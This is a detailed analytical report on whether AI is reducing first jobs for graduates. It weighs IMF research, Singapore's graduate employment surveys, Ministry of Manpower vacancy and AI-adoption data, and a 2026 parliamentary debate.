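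Each percentage point increase in demand for new skills raised local wages by 2.3 per cent and employment by 1.3 per cent. Demand rose by 3.3 points over the decade, which implies about 4.3 per cent more employment. But the researchers estimated the effect on population at 5.3 per cent, so many of the extra jobs may have gone to people who moved in. In Germany, where they could study only 2019 to 2023, each point raised wages by 0.9 per cent and had no clear effect on employment.

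### The 3.6 per cent

The researchers found no overall employment gain when they looked at AI skills alone. For this analysis they used a different method, comparing the change in employment after AI skills entered a zone's adverts with the change in zones that AI skills had not yet reached. In highly exposed occupations with low complementarity, where AI is more likely to replace people, employment after five years was 6.3 per cent lower for each percentage point of extra demand for AI skills.

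Demand actually rose by 0.57 of a point for workers in these occupations. Multiplying 6.3 by 0.57 gives the 3.6 per cent Georgieva quoted. A region with 10,000 such jobs would have about 360 fewer than an otherwise similar region without the rise in demand.

The shortfall of 360 could consist entirely of people who were never hired, without anyone losing a job. If the same occupations grew from 10,000 jobs to 10,500 in the comparison region, the affected region would have about 10,120, still more than it started with. These occupations make up about 30 per cent of employment, so a region with 10,000 of these jobs has around 33,000 jobs in total, and the missing 360 are roughly 1 per cent of that total.

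One result in the paper weakens the AI explanation. Employment in low-exposure occupations was also 4 to 5 per cent lower in the first and third years after AI skills arrived, though not clearly lower in the other years. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in exposed jobs may have spread to the rest of the local economy. But these regions may also have been struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case AI did not cause all of the 3.6 per cent.

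### What five years can say about chatbots

The employment records end in 2023, so the five-year effect can be measured only in regions that AI skills had reached by 2018. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 3.6 per cent figure mostly reflects an earlier generation of AI, and only the final year of data could contain much effect from chatbots. Generative AI can do far more office work than the software of 2018, so its effect could well be larger, but its five-year effect cannot be measured before the end of 2027.

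A newer IMF study of Asia does cover the years since ChatGPT appeared. It uses about 40 million online adverts from 19 economies, up to April 2026, as Lee (2026) explained for Korean readers in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*. The study compares occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same country, industry and month, and allows for how easily people can do each job from home. Demand for the two groups moved almost together until ChatGPT appeared. In 2024 and 2025, demand for the more exposed occupations fell behind by nearly 10 per cent in all. The gap then stopped widening, even though AI had progressed from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a day.

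Divya Kirti, an economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, concluded fairly hopefully that "employers do still want people in these jobs" but now want them to do more with AI. Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, reported Kirti's remarks two days after the panel. This is better evidence about generative AI than the January paper offers, but a figure for whole occupations can hide a much larger fall in adverts for beginners. If a fifth of the adverts were for beginners and the number for experienced people stayed the same, a 10 per cent fall overall would mean adverts for beginners had halved.

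### Whether the January paper measures first jobs

Jaumotte and colleagues wrote that their results pose challenges for young workers. They inferred this from the jobs young people do, which are more often highly exposed and low in complementarity. The 3.6 per cent figure covers workers of all ages. Lightcast records how much experience each employer asks for, but the researchers did not report a separate result for posts open to beginners.

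The IMF's researchers cited American studies by other economists for the claim that generative AI is reducing entry-level hiring. In her January post, Georgieva attributed the finding to emerging evidence from the US. Treating the IMF as a separate source of evidence for the fall in first jobs would therefore count the same American evidence twice.

The paper includes some evidence on vacancies from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who compared how many firms in each American commuting zone were using AI by 2019 with how vacancies changed between then and 2023. A difference in AI use of 0.18 percentage points, about the gap between Boston and Portland, Oregon, was associated with 2.5 per cent lower growth in vacancies for exposed jobs with low complementarity, compared with exposed jobs that AI is more likely to help. This analysis also doesn't separate beginners from experienced workers.

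Jaumotte and colleagues also found that software developers' share of American adverts shrank between 2021 and 2024, and they pointed to AI tools that increasingly automate the work. The end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain some of that decline.

### More work in low-paid services

New skills in general raised employment at both ends of the pay scale. The gains were largest in high-skill occupations such as management and engineering, but low-skill occupations also grew. The effects on clerical and manual jobs in the middle were smaller and not statistically significant.

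Jaumotte and colleagues think the gains at the bottom probably come from local spending. For example, an analyst who gets a better-paid job eats out more often and pays for more childcare, which creates work for local cooks and childcare workers. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of jobs and did not track the spending itself.

They also describe a less pleasant route to the same outcome, which economists call the Baumol effect. When technology lets fewer people do the same office work, the rest have to find jobs in trades where productivity grows slowly, many of which are low-paid services. The two routes can look alike in employment totals but are very different for a graduate, because the café job adds to the local economy in the first and replaces the office job the graduate would have had in the second.

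### Georgieva's three trends

At Davos in January, Georgieva described the effect on jobs as mixed. "Some roles grow; others disappear," she said, according to Free Press Journal's *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* (2026). On 16 October in Bangkok, she called the net impact positive. Kurtenbach reported that she described three trends from an IMF study: about 10 per cent of jobs may be transformed or newly created, repetitive work will disappear, and people who benefit from the investment boom will generate more service jobs. Kurtenbach did not name the study, but the January paper is the closest match.

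If that is the source, the 10 per cent is a loose version of the one advert in ten. That figure counts adverts rather than jobs, and an employer who adds Power BI to a list of requirements has not necessarily transformed the job. When the researchers adjusted the adverts to match the occupations people work in, the share in advanced economies fell by about 2 percentage points.

Middle-skill jobs gained nothing measurable from new skills, and the most vulnerable occupations had 3.6 per cent fewer jobs than they otherwise would have had. Both results are consistent with pressure on routine work, but the claim that repetitive work will be gone goes well beyond them.

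Georgieva's third trend has better support, since low-skill employment did grow where demand for new skills grew. But Jaumotte and colleagues studied the spread of skills up to 2023, before the investment boom, so the cause she gave on 12 October, construction and data-centre jobs, must rest on other evidence.

The paper supports the claim that new skills as a whole have a positive net effect on employment in the United States. The researchers found no overall gain from AI skills, and no sign that AI skills in particular create low-paid service work. They cite one contrary study, in which French firms that adopted AI hired more workers of different types, but warn that competitors may have been losing staff at the same time. On 15 October, the day before she called the net impact positive, Georgieva wrote that it was "still too early to predict the toll on employment", which is closer to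 what her staff found.

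## Singapore's survey of new graduates

The Singapore figures that journalists reported alongside Tharman's remarks come from the Joint Autonomous Universities Graduate Employment Survey. Every year, the country's six publicly funded universities ask their new graduates whether they have found work and how much they earn. The results show how many graduates have a first job soon after leaving university and what happened to the rest, but they cannot explain why employers hired fewer people.

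### How the survey works

The six universities are the National University of Singapore (NUS), Nanyang Technological University (NTU), Singapore Management University (SMU), the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), the Singapore Institute of Technology (SIT) and the Singapore University of Social Sciences (SUSS). They asked the 2025 cohort what they were doing on 1 November 2025, about six months after their final examinations. The joint press release, *More Support for Graduates in Seeking Employment as Employment Outcomes Dip* (SUSS, 2026), reports 14,397 replies and a response rate of 73.7 per cent. At NUS the rate was 68.2 per cent, just below the target of 70 per cent. More than a quarter of graduates did not answer, so the results will overstate employment if people without jobs are less willing to reply. The main results exclude law, medicine, pharmacy and architecture,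 because those graduates usually do practical training first and the universities survey them later.

The employment percentages are shares of the labour force, which is graduates who are working or looking for work. In 2025 the labour force made up 92.2 per cent of those who replied. Graduates who start a master's degree or take a long break are not counted, so the employment rate can fall simply because more graduates look for jobs. This accounts for some of the recent decline. From 2023 to 2025, full-time permanent employment fell by 9.3 percentage points as a share of the labour force, but by 6.8 points as a share of everyone who replied.

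Full-time permanent employment, the strictest measure, means at least 35 hours a week in a job that is not temporary. The universities count contracts of a year or longer as permanent, so some of these jobs have an end date. The Straits Times commentary *The fresh grad job is now a third-year job* (2026) called this confusing and suggested a separate category for fixed-term contracts.

With the 2025 results, the universities introduced a broader headline measure, "secured employment". It adds graduates who have accepted an offer but not started, and those setting up a business, according to CNA's *Fewer fresh graduates found work within 6 months in 2025* (2026). Earlier surveys counted both groups as unemployed. The Ministry of Education (2026) told parliament that the method had not changed and that the old measures were still available. That is true, but the figures are now easy to confuse.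 The 88.9 per cent in many news reports is the share who had secured employment, while 83.4 per cent were in work of any kind.

### The results from 2017 to 2025

The figures below are percentages of the labour force, and "any work" includes part-time, temporary and freelance jobs. The 2017 figures come from Human Resources Online, the 2018 to 2020 figures from NTU's *Fresh University Graduates Continue to Find Jobs Amid COVID-19* (2021), and most of the 2021 and 2022 figures from SUSS's *Strong employment outcomes for university graduates* (2023). The Straits Times (2026) printed figures for the last three years on the same basis.

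| Cohort | Universities | Full-time permanent | Any work | No job secured, still looking | Median monthly pay (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 | 78.4 | 88.9 | – | 3,400 |
| 2018 | 4 | 81.2 | 90.2 | 7.0 | 3,500 |
| 2019 | 4 | 81.7 | 90.7 | 6.4 | 3,600 |
| 2020 | 4 | 69.8 | 93.6 | 3.9 | 3,700 |
| 2021 | 4 | 84.0 | 94.4 | – | 3,800 |
| 2022 | 4 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 3.6 | 4,200 |
| 2023 | 6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 7.1 | 4,295 |
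| 2024 | 6 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 8.8 | 4,500 |
| 2025 | 6 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 11.1 | 4,500 |

In 2020, unusually, full-time permanent work fell sharply, yet more graduates than before had some kind of job. The government had set up pandemic traineeships, which the survey classed as part-time or temporary work, and 16.9 per cent of graduates in the labour force were in them.

The Straits Times commentary compared the share of new graduates who were unemployed and looking for work in 2022, 3.6 per cent, with 10.5 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure omits the 0.5 per cent who had not looked specifically for a full-time permanent job. The older surveys did not exclude this group, so 11.1 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with 2022.

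The 2022 survey also covered only four universities, leaving out SIT. That probably makes little difference, since excluding SIT raises full-time permanent employment only from 83.7 to 84.1 per cent in 2023 and from 79.4 to 79.5 per cent in 2024. SIT's move from surveying graduates in March to surveying them in November, starting with the 2025 cohort, may matter more. Unless its students also finished earlier, they had less time to find work before the survey. In the two groups of courses that SIT does not teach, humanities and sciences, full-time permanent employment fell by 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points in 2025, compared with 5 points overall. This suggests that part of the latest drop could come from the change of survey date, but it is only weak evidence because those courses differ in other ways.

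The universities conducted the 2022 survey on 1 November, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. It was the last survey before chatbots and also marked the peak of the post-pandemic boom, so measuring the fall from 2022 can't separate the end of the boom from the arrival of generative AI.

### Where the full-time jobs went

The figures are per 1,000 graduates in the labour force in each of the two cohorts. The 2022 split between those waiting to start a job and those still looking comes from MustShareNews' *More Fresh Graduates In S’pore Found Full-Time Jobs In 2022* (2023). The 2025 column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.

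| About six months after final examinations | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time permanent work | 875 | 744 | −131 |
| Part-time or temporary work | 45 | 72 | +27 |
| Freelance work | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Accepted an offer or starting a business | 26 | 56 | +30 |
| No job secured, still looking | 36 | 111 | +75 |

Of the 131 missing full-time jobs, 75 correspond to people who had no work or job offer and were not starting a business. Another 27 correspond to part-time or temporary work, mostly taken by people who could not get a permanent offer, whose number rose from 8 to 31. The remaining 30 correspond to people who had a job offer or were preparing to start a business, a smaller problem because their first job was only delayed.

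Most graduates still looking for work in 2025 had received no offers, rather than being too choosy. Of the 111 still looking, about 85 had applied and received no offer, roughly double the 41 in 2023. About 20 had turned down a full-time permanent offer, slightly fewer than in 2023.

Many graduates without a job after six months find work later. The universities checked wage records for the 2024 cohort, whose employment rate after six months was 2 percentage points lower than the 2023 cohort's. After twelve months, 95 per cent of both cohorts had a wage record. For the 2025 cohort, the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Fresh Graduate Employment* (2026) put employment after twelve months at around nine in ten, similar to earlier cohorts. These figures are hard to reconcile with Tharman's account of a queue that lengthens each year, at least in Singapore. If most of each cohort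 finds work within a year, few people are left to compete with the next one. But a wage record shows only that a graduate was paid, so someone who gave up on banking and took shifts in a shop would have one too.

### Whether exposed degrees fell further

If AI is behind the decline, full-time permanent employment should have fallen most among graduates whose degrees lead to occupations exposed to AI. The universities publish results for eight groups of courses. The percentages of graduates in full-time permanent work below come from NTU's release, The Straits Times (2025) and the Ministry of Education's tables. The 2019 figures cover four universities, the 2022 figures five, and the later figures six.

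| Course group | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Since 2022 | Since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, design and media | 62.4 | 72.2 | 62.0 | 50.0 | −22.2 | −12.4 |
| Engineering | 83.3 | 91.6 | 77.2 | 72.1 | −19.5 | −11.2 |
| Information and digital technologies | 92.7 | 92.8 | 82.7 | 78.3 | −14.5 | −14.4 |
| Business | 88.8 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 77.8 | −13.2 | −11.0 |
| Sciences | 71.5 | 80.5 | 72.3 | 69.1 | −11.4 | −2.4 |
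| Built environment | 87.3 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 78.2 | −10.9 | −9.1 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 74.5 | 80.3 | 72.1 | 70.7 | −9.6 | −3.8 |
| Health sciences | 88.4 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.2 | −5.0 | +0.8 |

The share of arts, design and media graduates in full-time permanent work fell by 12 points in 2025, the largest fall of any group. The share in freelance, part-time or temporary work rose by 7.2 points, the share about to start a job or business rose by 0.7, and the share with nothing secured rose by 4.1, from 12.0 to 16.1 per cent. The result fits the AI explanation, because programs that generate text and pictures compete directly with some of these graduates. However, the share in full-time permanent work also fell in 2020, to 50.1 per cent, when no such programs were in wide use. Employers seem to cut permanent creative jobs quickly in any bad year.

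Khan's split of exposed jobs roughly sorts the other degrees into a riskier group, business and information technology, and a safer group, engineering, science and health. Since 2022 the riskier group has fallen by an average of 13.9 points, against 12.0 for the safer group. The gap is small and exists only because health did so well. Engineering fell further than computing, even though the split puts it in the safer group.

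The fall in full-time permanent employment from 2023 to 2025, when the survey covered the same six universities, looks even less like an AI effect because it was similar across fields: 9.8 percentage points in business, 9.3 in computing, 9.1 in engineering and 9.9 in sciences.

Starting from 2019 gives a different result. Business and computing are then down 12.7 points on average and the other three groups only 4.3, with computing down the most. The base year matters because computing graduates were already close to full employment in 2019, so the boom could hardly raise their rate, while it temporarily raised the rates for science and engineering graduates. A normal year like 2019 is arguably a better starting point than a boom year. The test is still weak evidence, because its result depends so much on the base year, the universities included have changed since 2019, and engineering and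 built environment have also fallen a long way.

Pay offers a little more evidence that the job market for computing graduates has weakened. The boom raised their median starting salary from S$4,400 in 2019 to S$5,500, where it has stayed since 2023, while every other group's has risen. Their pay could have stalled because AI reduced demand for junior programmers, or simply because technology firms stopped competing for them.

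Results for individual courses are even more mixed. According to the Ministry of Education, 84.1 per cent of NUS computer science graduates in the labour force had full-time permanent work in 2025, as did 92.1 per cent of those in information systems but only 65.1 per cent of those in data science and analytics. SUTD's article *AI reshaping and creating Singapore jobs* gave the data science figure as about 75 per cent in full-time employment, but in the ministry's table 75.2 per cent is the share in any kind of work. Accountancy graduates, whose future tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do, reached 90.9 per cent, ahead of nursing honours graduates at 87.7 per cent. Biomedical and environmental engineers were at 64.4 and 63.3 per cent. These figures show levels for one year, not changes, and some courses are small, but exposure to AI is clearly a poor guide to who gets a job.

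Part of the difficulty is that the graduate survey groups people by what they studied, while the exposure index for Singapore described in SMU's *Measuring AI's Impact on Jobs* scores occupations and tasks. A history graduate may end up in a bank, a school or a software company. If a firm that hires graduates of any discipline for its junior office jobs cut all those jobs because of AI, the loss would be spread across many rows of the survey's table.

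### The private colleges

Graduates of private colleges do much worse than those of the public universities. The private colleges teach degrees that outside universities award, and a government agency, SkillsFuture Singapore, surveys their graduates separately. Mothership's *46.9% of private uni fresh graduates in S'pore find full-time jobs* (2026) reports that 78.9 per cent had secured jobs within six months, but only 46.9 per cent had full-time permanent ones. About 24 per cent were in part-time or temporary work. Those with full-time jobs earned a median of S$3,500 a month, S$1,000 less than public university graduates.

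Full-time permanent employment fell earlier and more suddenly among private-college graduates than among public university graduates. It dropped from 58.7 to 46.4 per cent between the 2023 and 2024 surveys (Mothership, 2025), then barely changed. At the public universities, it fell by 4.3 points in 2024 and 5 points in 2025. Employers with fewer vacancies can be choosier, and graduates of less prestigious colleges are likely to be affected first. If AI were steadily removing junior tasks, the private-college rate should have fallen further in 2025 as the tools improved, unless the graduates who still found permanent jobs were going into work that AI barely affects.

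### A hiring boom that ended

The universities explained their results differently. In their joint press release, they said vacancies had fallen from the post-pandemic peak as fewer people changed jobs and firms hired more slowly, and that employers had become cautious because of economic uncertainty and geopolitical developments. They singled out information and communications as a sector with subdued hiring. The Ministry of Manpower's *Oral Answer to PQ on Impact of AI on fresh graduate hiring* (2026) similarly described graduate employment as broadly stable over the decade, with cyclical ups and downs.

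The end of the boom can explain the whole fall in the full-time permanent employment rate up to 2024. The rate that year was 79.4 per cent of graduates in the labour force, within the range of 2017 to 2019. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, it was 81.7 per cent, so 5.8 of the 13.1 points lost since 2022 were gains made during the boom.

In 2025, however, the share of graduates in full-time permanent work was 7.3 points lower than in 2019, and lower than in any other year in the table except 2020. That is 73 fewer per 1,000 graduates. Part-time and temporary work hardly changed, at 72 against 70. The number waiting to start a job or setting up a business rose by 27, and the number looking for work rose by 47. Later start dates may therefore explain over a third of the gap, but not the increase in graduates still looking for work.

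Something besides the fading boom must have pushed the rate down, and US tariffs are a plausible cause. They came in 2025, while this cohort was applying for jobs, and Singapore's economy depends on trade. Selena Ling, chief economist at OCBC Bank, told The Straits Times that tariff uncertainty may have slowed investment and hiring, though she also thought AI might be automating entry-level work. The energy shock that appears in some accounts of the weak market cannot have affected this survey, which the universities carried out in November 2025. The Straits Times commentary, published in May 2026, described restrictions on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz as a new threat to a recovery that had begun earlier that year.

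Slower changes also affect the graduate market. Almost 20,000 graduates entered the labour market in 2025, compared with about 15,000 a decade earlier. According to the commentary, firms may also be giving interns the projects that first-year employees used to do, though there is no proof of this. The Institute for Adult Learning, a research and training body within SUSS, argues that the graduate market tightened from about 2014, when the long rise in the share of managers with degrees began to level off. That may be true of promotion, but it is hard to see in the survey, where full-time permanent employment rose from 2017 to 2019 and was higher still by 2022.

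Median graduate pay stayed at S$4,500 in 2025, after rising over the previous two years while full-time employment fell. SUSS's *Higher Salaries for University Graduates Despite Uncertainties in the Global Economy* (2025) put the increase in its headline. These figures seem at first to contradict the idea of a slump, since pay should drop if employers want fewer graduates.

The median pay figure covers only graduates in full-time permanent jobs. Suppose five graduates receive offers of S$3,500, S$4,000, S$4,500, S$5,000 and S$5,500. The median is S$4,500. If the employer offering S$3,500 withdraws its offer, the median rises to S$4,750, although none of the other offers has changed. Large employers also tend to fix a starting salary for the year and adjust how many people they hire. The clearest case was during the pandemic in 2020, when full-time permanent employment fell by almost 12 percentage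 points and median pay rose by S$100.

Steady pay is therefore consistent with both an ordinary slump and AI replacing workers, so it does not point to either one. A firm that replaced half its trainees with software could keep paying the rest the same.

### The June 2026 count

The newest figures, which the Ministry of Manpower gave parliament in August, cover around 18,000 graduates of the six universities in the 2026 cohort. In June, 9,100 were in work, 3,600 were looking for work and 5,400 were outside the labour force, mostly by choice. That puts unemployment in June at 28 per cent of those working or looking, which looks far worse than the 11.1 per cent in the November 2025 survey.

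The two numbers are not comparable. The June figure was taken only a month or two after the graduates finished their examinations, while the universities wait about six months. Even a few weeks can make a large difference. The employment rate for the 2025 cohort, measured as a share of all graduates, including those not looking for work, rose from 51.9 per cent in June to 55.6 per cent in July. The June figure also comes from the ministry's general labour force survey and covers only residents of Singapore, as Tay (2025) noted in *More fresh graduates found jobs compared with 2024 cohort* when the ministry first released such figures.

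The proper comparison is with earlier Junes, for which the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour market outcomes of fresh university graduates* (2025) gives the numbers.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 8,600 | 9,300 | 9,100 |
| Looking for work | 4,300 | 6,000 | 3,600 |
| Outside the labour force | 5,100 | 2,700 | 5,400 |

Unemployment among these graduates rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 39 per cent in 2025, then fell to 28 per cent in 2026. It fell because twice as many graduates were outside the labour force, while 200 fewer were in work in June 2026 than a year earlier. The ministry says that those outside the labour force are mainly studying further or taking a break. Some may have chosen a master's degree because they expected a hard job search, and they will look for a first job later.

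Good employment figures in June do not guarantee good figures in November. In June 2025 the ministry reported that 700 more graduates were in work than a year before and that a larger share had permanent jobs, yet in the universities' survey that November, the full-time permanent employment rate was the lowest since the pandemic. The universities normally publish their results in February or March, so the six-month figures for the 2026 cohort should be out in early 2027.

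## Singapore's vacancies, employers and government

The graduate survey counts the people who found a first job, but not vacancies. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower counts those every quarter, and in 2026 it also published a survey of what firms did after adopting AI. Officials have used both sources to argue that AI has not yet greatly reduced the number of first jobs for graduates.

### Vacancies from 2024 to 2026

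In August 2026 the member of parliament Wan Rizal asked how much of a recent fall in vacancies came from entry-level jobs, and whether AI had caused it. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Trends in Job Vacancies* (2026) put total vacancies at 77,700 in December 2025 and 73,300 in March 2026. Over those three months, entry-level vacancies for professionals, managers, executives and technicians (PMETs, the official label for the jobs most graduates seek) rose slightly, from 32,500 to 32,800, and the ministry concluded that the fall did not come from entry-level jobs. Most of the fall came from outside the PMET group, where vacancies dropped from 36,000 to 32,100, according to the ministry's *Labour Market Report First Quarter 2026* (2026).

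The data are less reassuring over a longer period. The table adds the ministry's earlier figures, the June 2025 total as MustShareNews' *Unemployment inches up among residents under 30 in Q2* first reported it, and the latest count, from June 2026.

| | All vacancies | Entry-level PMET vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 34,600 |
| March 2025 | 80,100 | – |
| June 2025 | 76,900 | – |
| December 2025 | 77,700 | 32,500 |
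| March 2026 | 73,300 | 32,800 |
| June 2026 | 68,600 | about 31,000 |

The last entry-level figure, roughly 31,000 for June, is an estimate. It is based on Leow (2026), *Laid-off locals took longer to find work in Q2 2026*, which reported that entry-level PMET posts made up 45.3 per cent of the 68,600 vacancies. The same calculation for December 2025 gives about 800 more than the published number, so the June estimate could be wrong by a similar amount.

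Entry-level vacancies fell by 6 per cent during 2025. The Ministry of Manpower wrote in *Job Vacancies 2025* (2026) that they had "remained in the 30,000 range", a range wide enough to include a fall of 13 per cent. Average total vacancies were slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024, so openings for beginners seem to have declined somewhat relative to others that year.

In 2026 the pattern reversed. Total vacancies fell 12 per cent between December and June, while the entry-level share rose from 42.9 to 45.3 per cent. If employers were using AI mainly to avoid hiring beginners, that share should have fallen. But Leow attributed the latest drop in vacancies to fewer openings for professionals in finance and in information and communications, two sectors that use a lot of AI and hire many graduates.

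According to Magzter's *NUMBER OF ENTRYLEVEL VACANCIES RISES*, entry-level vacancies grew from 26,000 in September 2024 to 39,000 in September 2025. But the ministry's vacancy survey found only 38,200 PMET vacancies across all levels of seniority in September 2025. The 39,000 probably includes entry-level jobs of all kinds, such as waiting tables, and does not belong in the same series as the PMET figures.

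### What the ministry calls entry-level

The ministry counts a PMET vacancy as entry-level if it suits new graduates, the employer has advertised it on a job portal to recruit locally, and the minimum salary is between S$2,300 and S$5,000 a month. The definition sets no limit on experience.

The ministry also asks employers how much experience each vacancy requires. In September 2025, only 21.1 per cent of PMET vacancies, or about 8,100 posts, were open to people with none. Another 13.5 per cent required one year, bringing the total to about 13,200. Yet three months later the ministry counted 32,500 entry-level vacancies, around four-fifths of all PMET vacancies at the time. The experience figures cover only the public sector and private firms with at least 25 employees, while the entry-level count also draws on job portals. Small firms could account for some of the gap, but hardly all of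 it. Employers must have asked for experience that new graduates don't have for many of the 32,500 posts.

The count leaves out vacancies advertised above S$5,000, so it probably misses some first jobs for computing graduates, whose median starting salary is S$5,500. A sharp fall in well-paid junior programming jobs might therefore barely show up in the official series.

The entry-level total also combines unrelated jobs, so a shortage of nurses can keep it steady while openings for programmers disappear. The ministry's examples include nursing, social work, pre-primary teaching, auditing and IT support. In health and social services, 54.4 per cent of all vacancies are entry-level PMET posts. The information and communications sector had 200 entry-level vacancies for software developers in March 2026, 130 for IT support technicians and 80 for computer engineers, according to a private college's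 press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Top Hiring Industries in Singapore for Fresh Graduates* (2026). Together these make up little more than 1 per cent of the 32,800, though the college offered them as proof of "concrete entry-level demand". The figures exclude programming jobs in other sectors, such as banking and manufacturing.

### Two years' experience for a first job

Just over half of PMET vacancies (51.1 per cent) required two to five years' experience. The requirement is heaviest in the sectors that use the most AI. The table compares the share of firms that had adopted AI in 2026 with the experience employers asked for across all vacancies in September 2025. All figures are percentages.

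| Sector | Firms using AI | No experience | 1 year | 2 to 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 74.1 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 63.9 |
| Professional services | 57.5 | 14.0 | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Finance and insurance | 56.4 | 17.0 | 7.9 | 39.1 |
| All sectors | 28.5 | 31.5 | 20.2 | 39.6 |

The ministry attributes this to these sectors' need for people to do complex and risky work, such as data engineering and managing financial risk. The figures do not establish that AI is shutting out beginners. They cover a single year, so they cannot show whether employers ask for more experience than before, and software firms may have wanted experienced people long before chatbots. The average for all sectors also includes cleaners and waiters, who need little experience.

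Employers and recruiters provide evidence that the bar for entry-level jobs is rising. In August, CNA's *Fresh tech grads worry AI raising bar for entry-level jobs* (2026) reported that employers increasingly want entry-level hires who can solve business problems and work faster and more independently. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, found that the share of entry-level workers with internship experience had risen in every major job function in Singapore and was close to one in three in some industries. Salmon (2026), in *Singapore graduate jobs hold up better than senior hiring*, noted that not every student can afford an internship or turn one into a paid job.

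AI could raise employers' requirements for junior jobs by taking over the simple tasks and leaving those that need judgement. A weak job market could also raise them, because an employer with many applicants can hold out for one who has done the work before.

Employers who hold out for experienced candidates do not always find them. The share of PMET vacancies that stayed open for at least six months rose from 14.4 per cent in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025, and three-quarters of those long-unfilled posts required two or more years' experience. Data scientists were among the hardest to find, though NUS's data science graduates had one of the weaker results in the graduate survey that same year. The ministry has been urging firms to replace what it calls "plug-and-play" hiring, where new employees must be useful on their first day, with "plug-train-play". Its advice in the press release for *Job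 Vacancies 2025* included subsidised schemes for retraining new hires.

### What firms did after adopting AI

The ministry's AI survey is the most direct Singaporean evidence on the cause. It found that 28.5 per cent of firms had adopted AI. In its August reply to Wan Rizal, the ministry said 6 per cent of these firms had cut headcount and 8 per cent had reduced hiring, while 19 per cent had redesigned roles and 14 per cent had created AI-related jobs.

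Out of every 1,000 firms, 285 use AI. About 17 of those have cut headcount, 23 have lowered hiring, 54 have redesigned roles and 40 have created AI-related jobs. A firm may be counted in more than one of these groups. About 2.3 per cent of all firms have lowered hiring because of AI, or 2.4 per cent if adoption is rounded to three in ten.

The ministry had worded the result differently in June, when its first-quarter report said that 6.2 per cent of firms had reduced "headcount or hiring". The two versions conflict, because if 8 per cent of firms lowered hiring, at least 8 per cent reduced headcount or hiring. Most likely, 6.2 per cent is the figure for headcount alone and the June wording was loose. The trade union federation NTUC repeated the June comparison in *Labour Market Report 1Q 2026* (2026), telling members that firms were three times more likely to redesign jobs than to reduce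 headcount. The ratio of firms redesigning jobs to firms lowering hiring, which matters more to graduates, is closer to two to one.

A count of firms can also badly understate the effect on jobs, because it gives a bank with 10,000 employees the same weight as a shop with ten. Small and medium-sized firms employ about 70 per cent of Singapore's workforce. Suppose that 1,000 firms employ 100,000 people in the same proportion, with 1,000 people at each of 30 large firms and about 72 at each of the other 970. The 2.3 per cent of firms that lowered hiring in the survey would then be 23 firms. They would employ fewer than 1,700 people, under 2 per cent of the workforce, if they were all small, but 23,000 people, or 23 per cent, if they were all large.

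Large employers may have been the first to cut entry-level hiring. According to LinkedIn data reported by Salmon, entry-level hiring rose by 152 per cent at small companies and more than doubled at mid-sized ones between 2023 and 2025, but fell by 4.4 per cent overall in the latest year. Large employers still hire the most beginners, so they may well have cut their intake. However, the two figures cover different periods, and part of the growth could come from more small firms using LinkedIn.

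The ministry's percentages also don't show the size of each cut. A firm that hired nine graduates instead of ten counts the same as one that cancelled its graduate scheme. The percentages exclude firms that haven't adopted AI but have stopped hiring because they expect to adopt it.

AI adoption alone is a poor predictor of whether a sector gains or loses jobs. Professional services and finance have adopted AI at almost the same rate, but in 2025 employment fell by 2,500 in professional services and grew by 8,900 in finance. Information and communications, the heaviest user, lost 5,800 jobs that year and has lost about 12,000 since the start of 2023. The timing of those losses is consistent with both the effects of AI and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom.

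### The debate in Parliament

The labour movement brought the issue to Parliament on 5 May 2026 with a motion calling for an AI transition with "no jobless growth". Ng Chee Meng, a member of parliament who leads NTUC, said that AI was reducing the need for junior staff to spend long hours on data processing and standard modelling. In *Motion on ‘An Artificial Intelligence Transition with No Jobless Growth’*, Ng (2026) described young graduates asking where to start "when the first rung is now higher".

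Ng asked for better forecasts of which jobs will change, more support for firms that train workers as they adopt AI, earlier career guidance for students, and faster help for people who lose their jobs. One of the successes he cited was a small accounting firm where junior auditors used to spend hours scanning journal entries and relied heavily on managers for technical guidance. The firm now uses automation and a chatbot, which leaves staff free for work that needs professional judgement. Those juniors are probably better off, but without those hours of scanning to do, the firm may need fewer of them next year.

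The next day, Jamus Lim, an economist and opposition member of parliament, made the case about hiring more directly in *Speech by Jamus Lim On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition* (2026). He argued that AI had so far displaced few existing workers but that new hiring had already visibly slowed. Firms value experienced staff, so they would rather move them to other work and recruit fewer beginners than dismiss anyone. Lim called this a "Great Hesitation" and wanted policy to focus on getting firms to hire.

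The layoff figures broadly support him. In the first quarter of 2026, employers laid off 0.8 of every 1,000 resident employees under 30, compared with 3.1 of every 1,000 in their fifties. Total layoffs then rose to 4,620 in the second quarter, the most since the end of 2020, and to 4,800 in the third, according to Xinhua's *Singapore employment growth accelerates to 27,700 in Q3* (2026). Employers mostly cited reorganisation as the reason.

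Officials had answered worries about AI by pointing out that vacancies for PMETs in exposed sectors outnumbered layoffs there by about ten to one. Lim replied that "an opening does not a job make", and the ministry's recruitment rate supports his point. In late 2025 employers hired the equivalent of 2 per cent of their workforce each month. The rate fell to 1.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 per cent in the second. Much of the first drop occurred because the monthly resignation rate fell from 1.3 to 1 per cent, a record low, which left firms with fewer people to replace. In the second quarter, hiring fell again even though resignations held steady.

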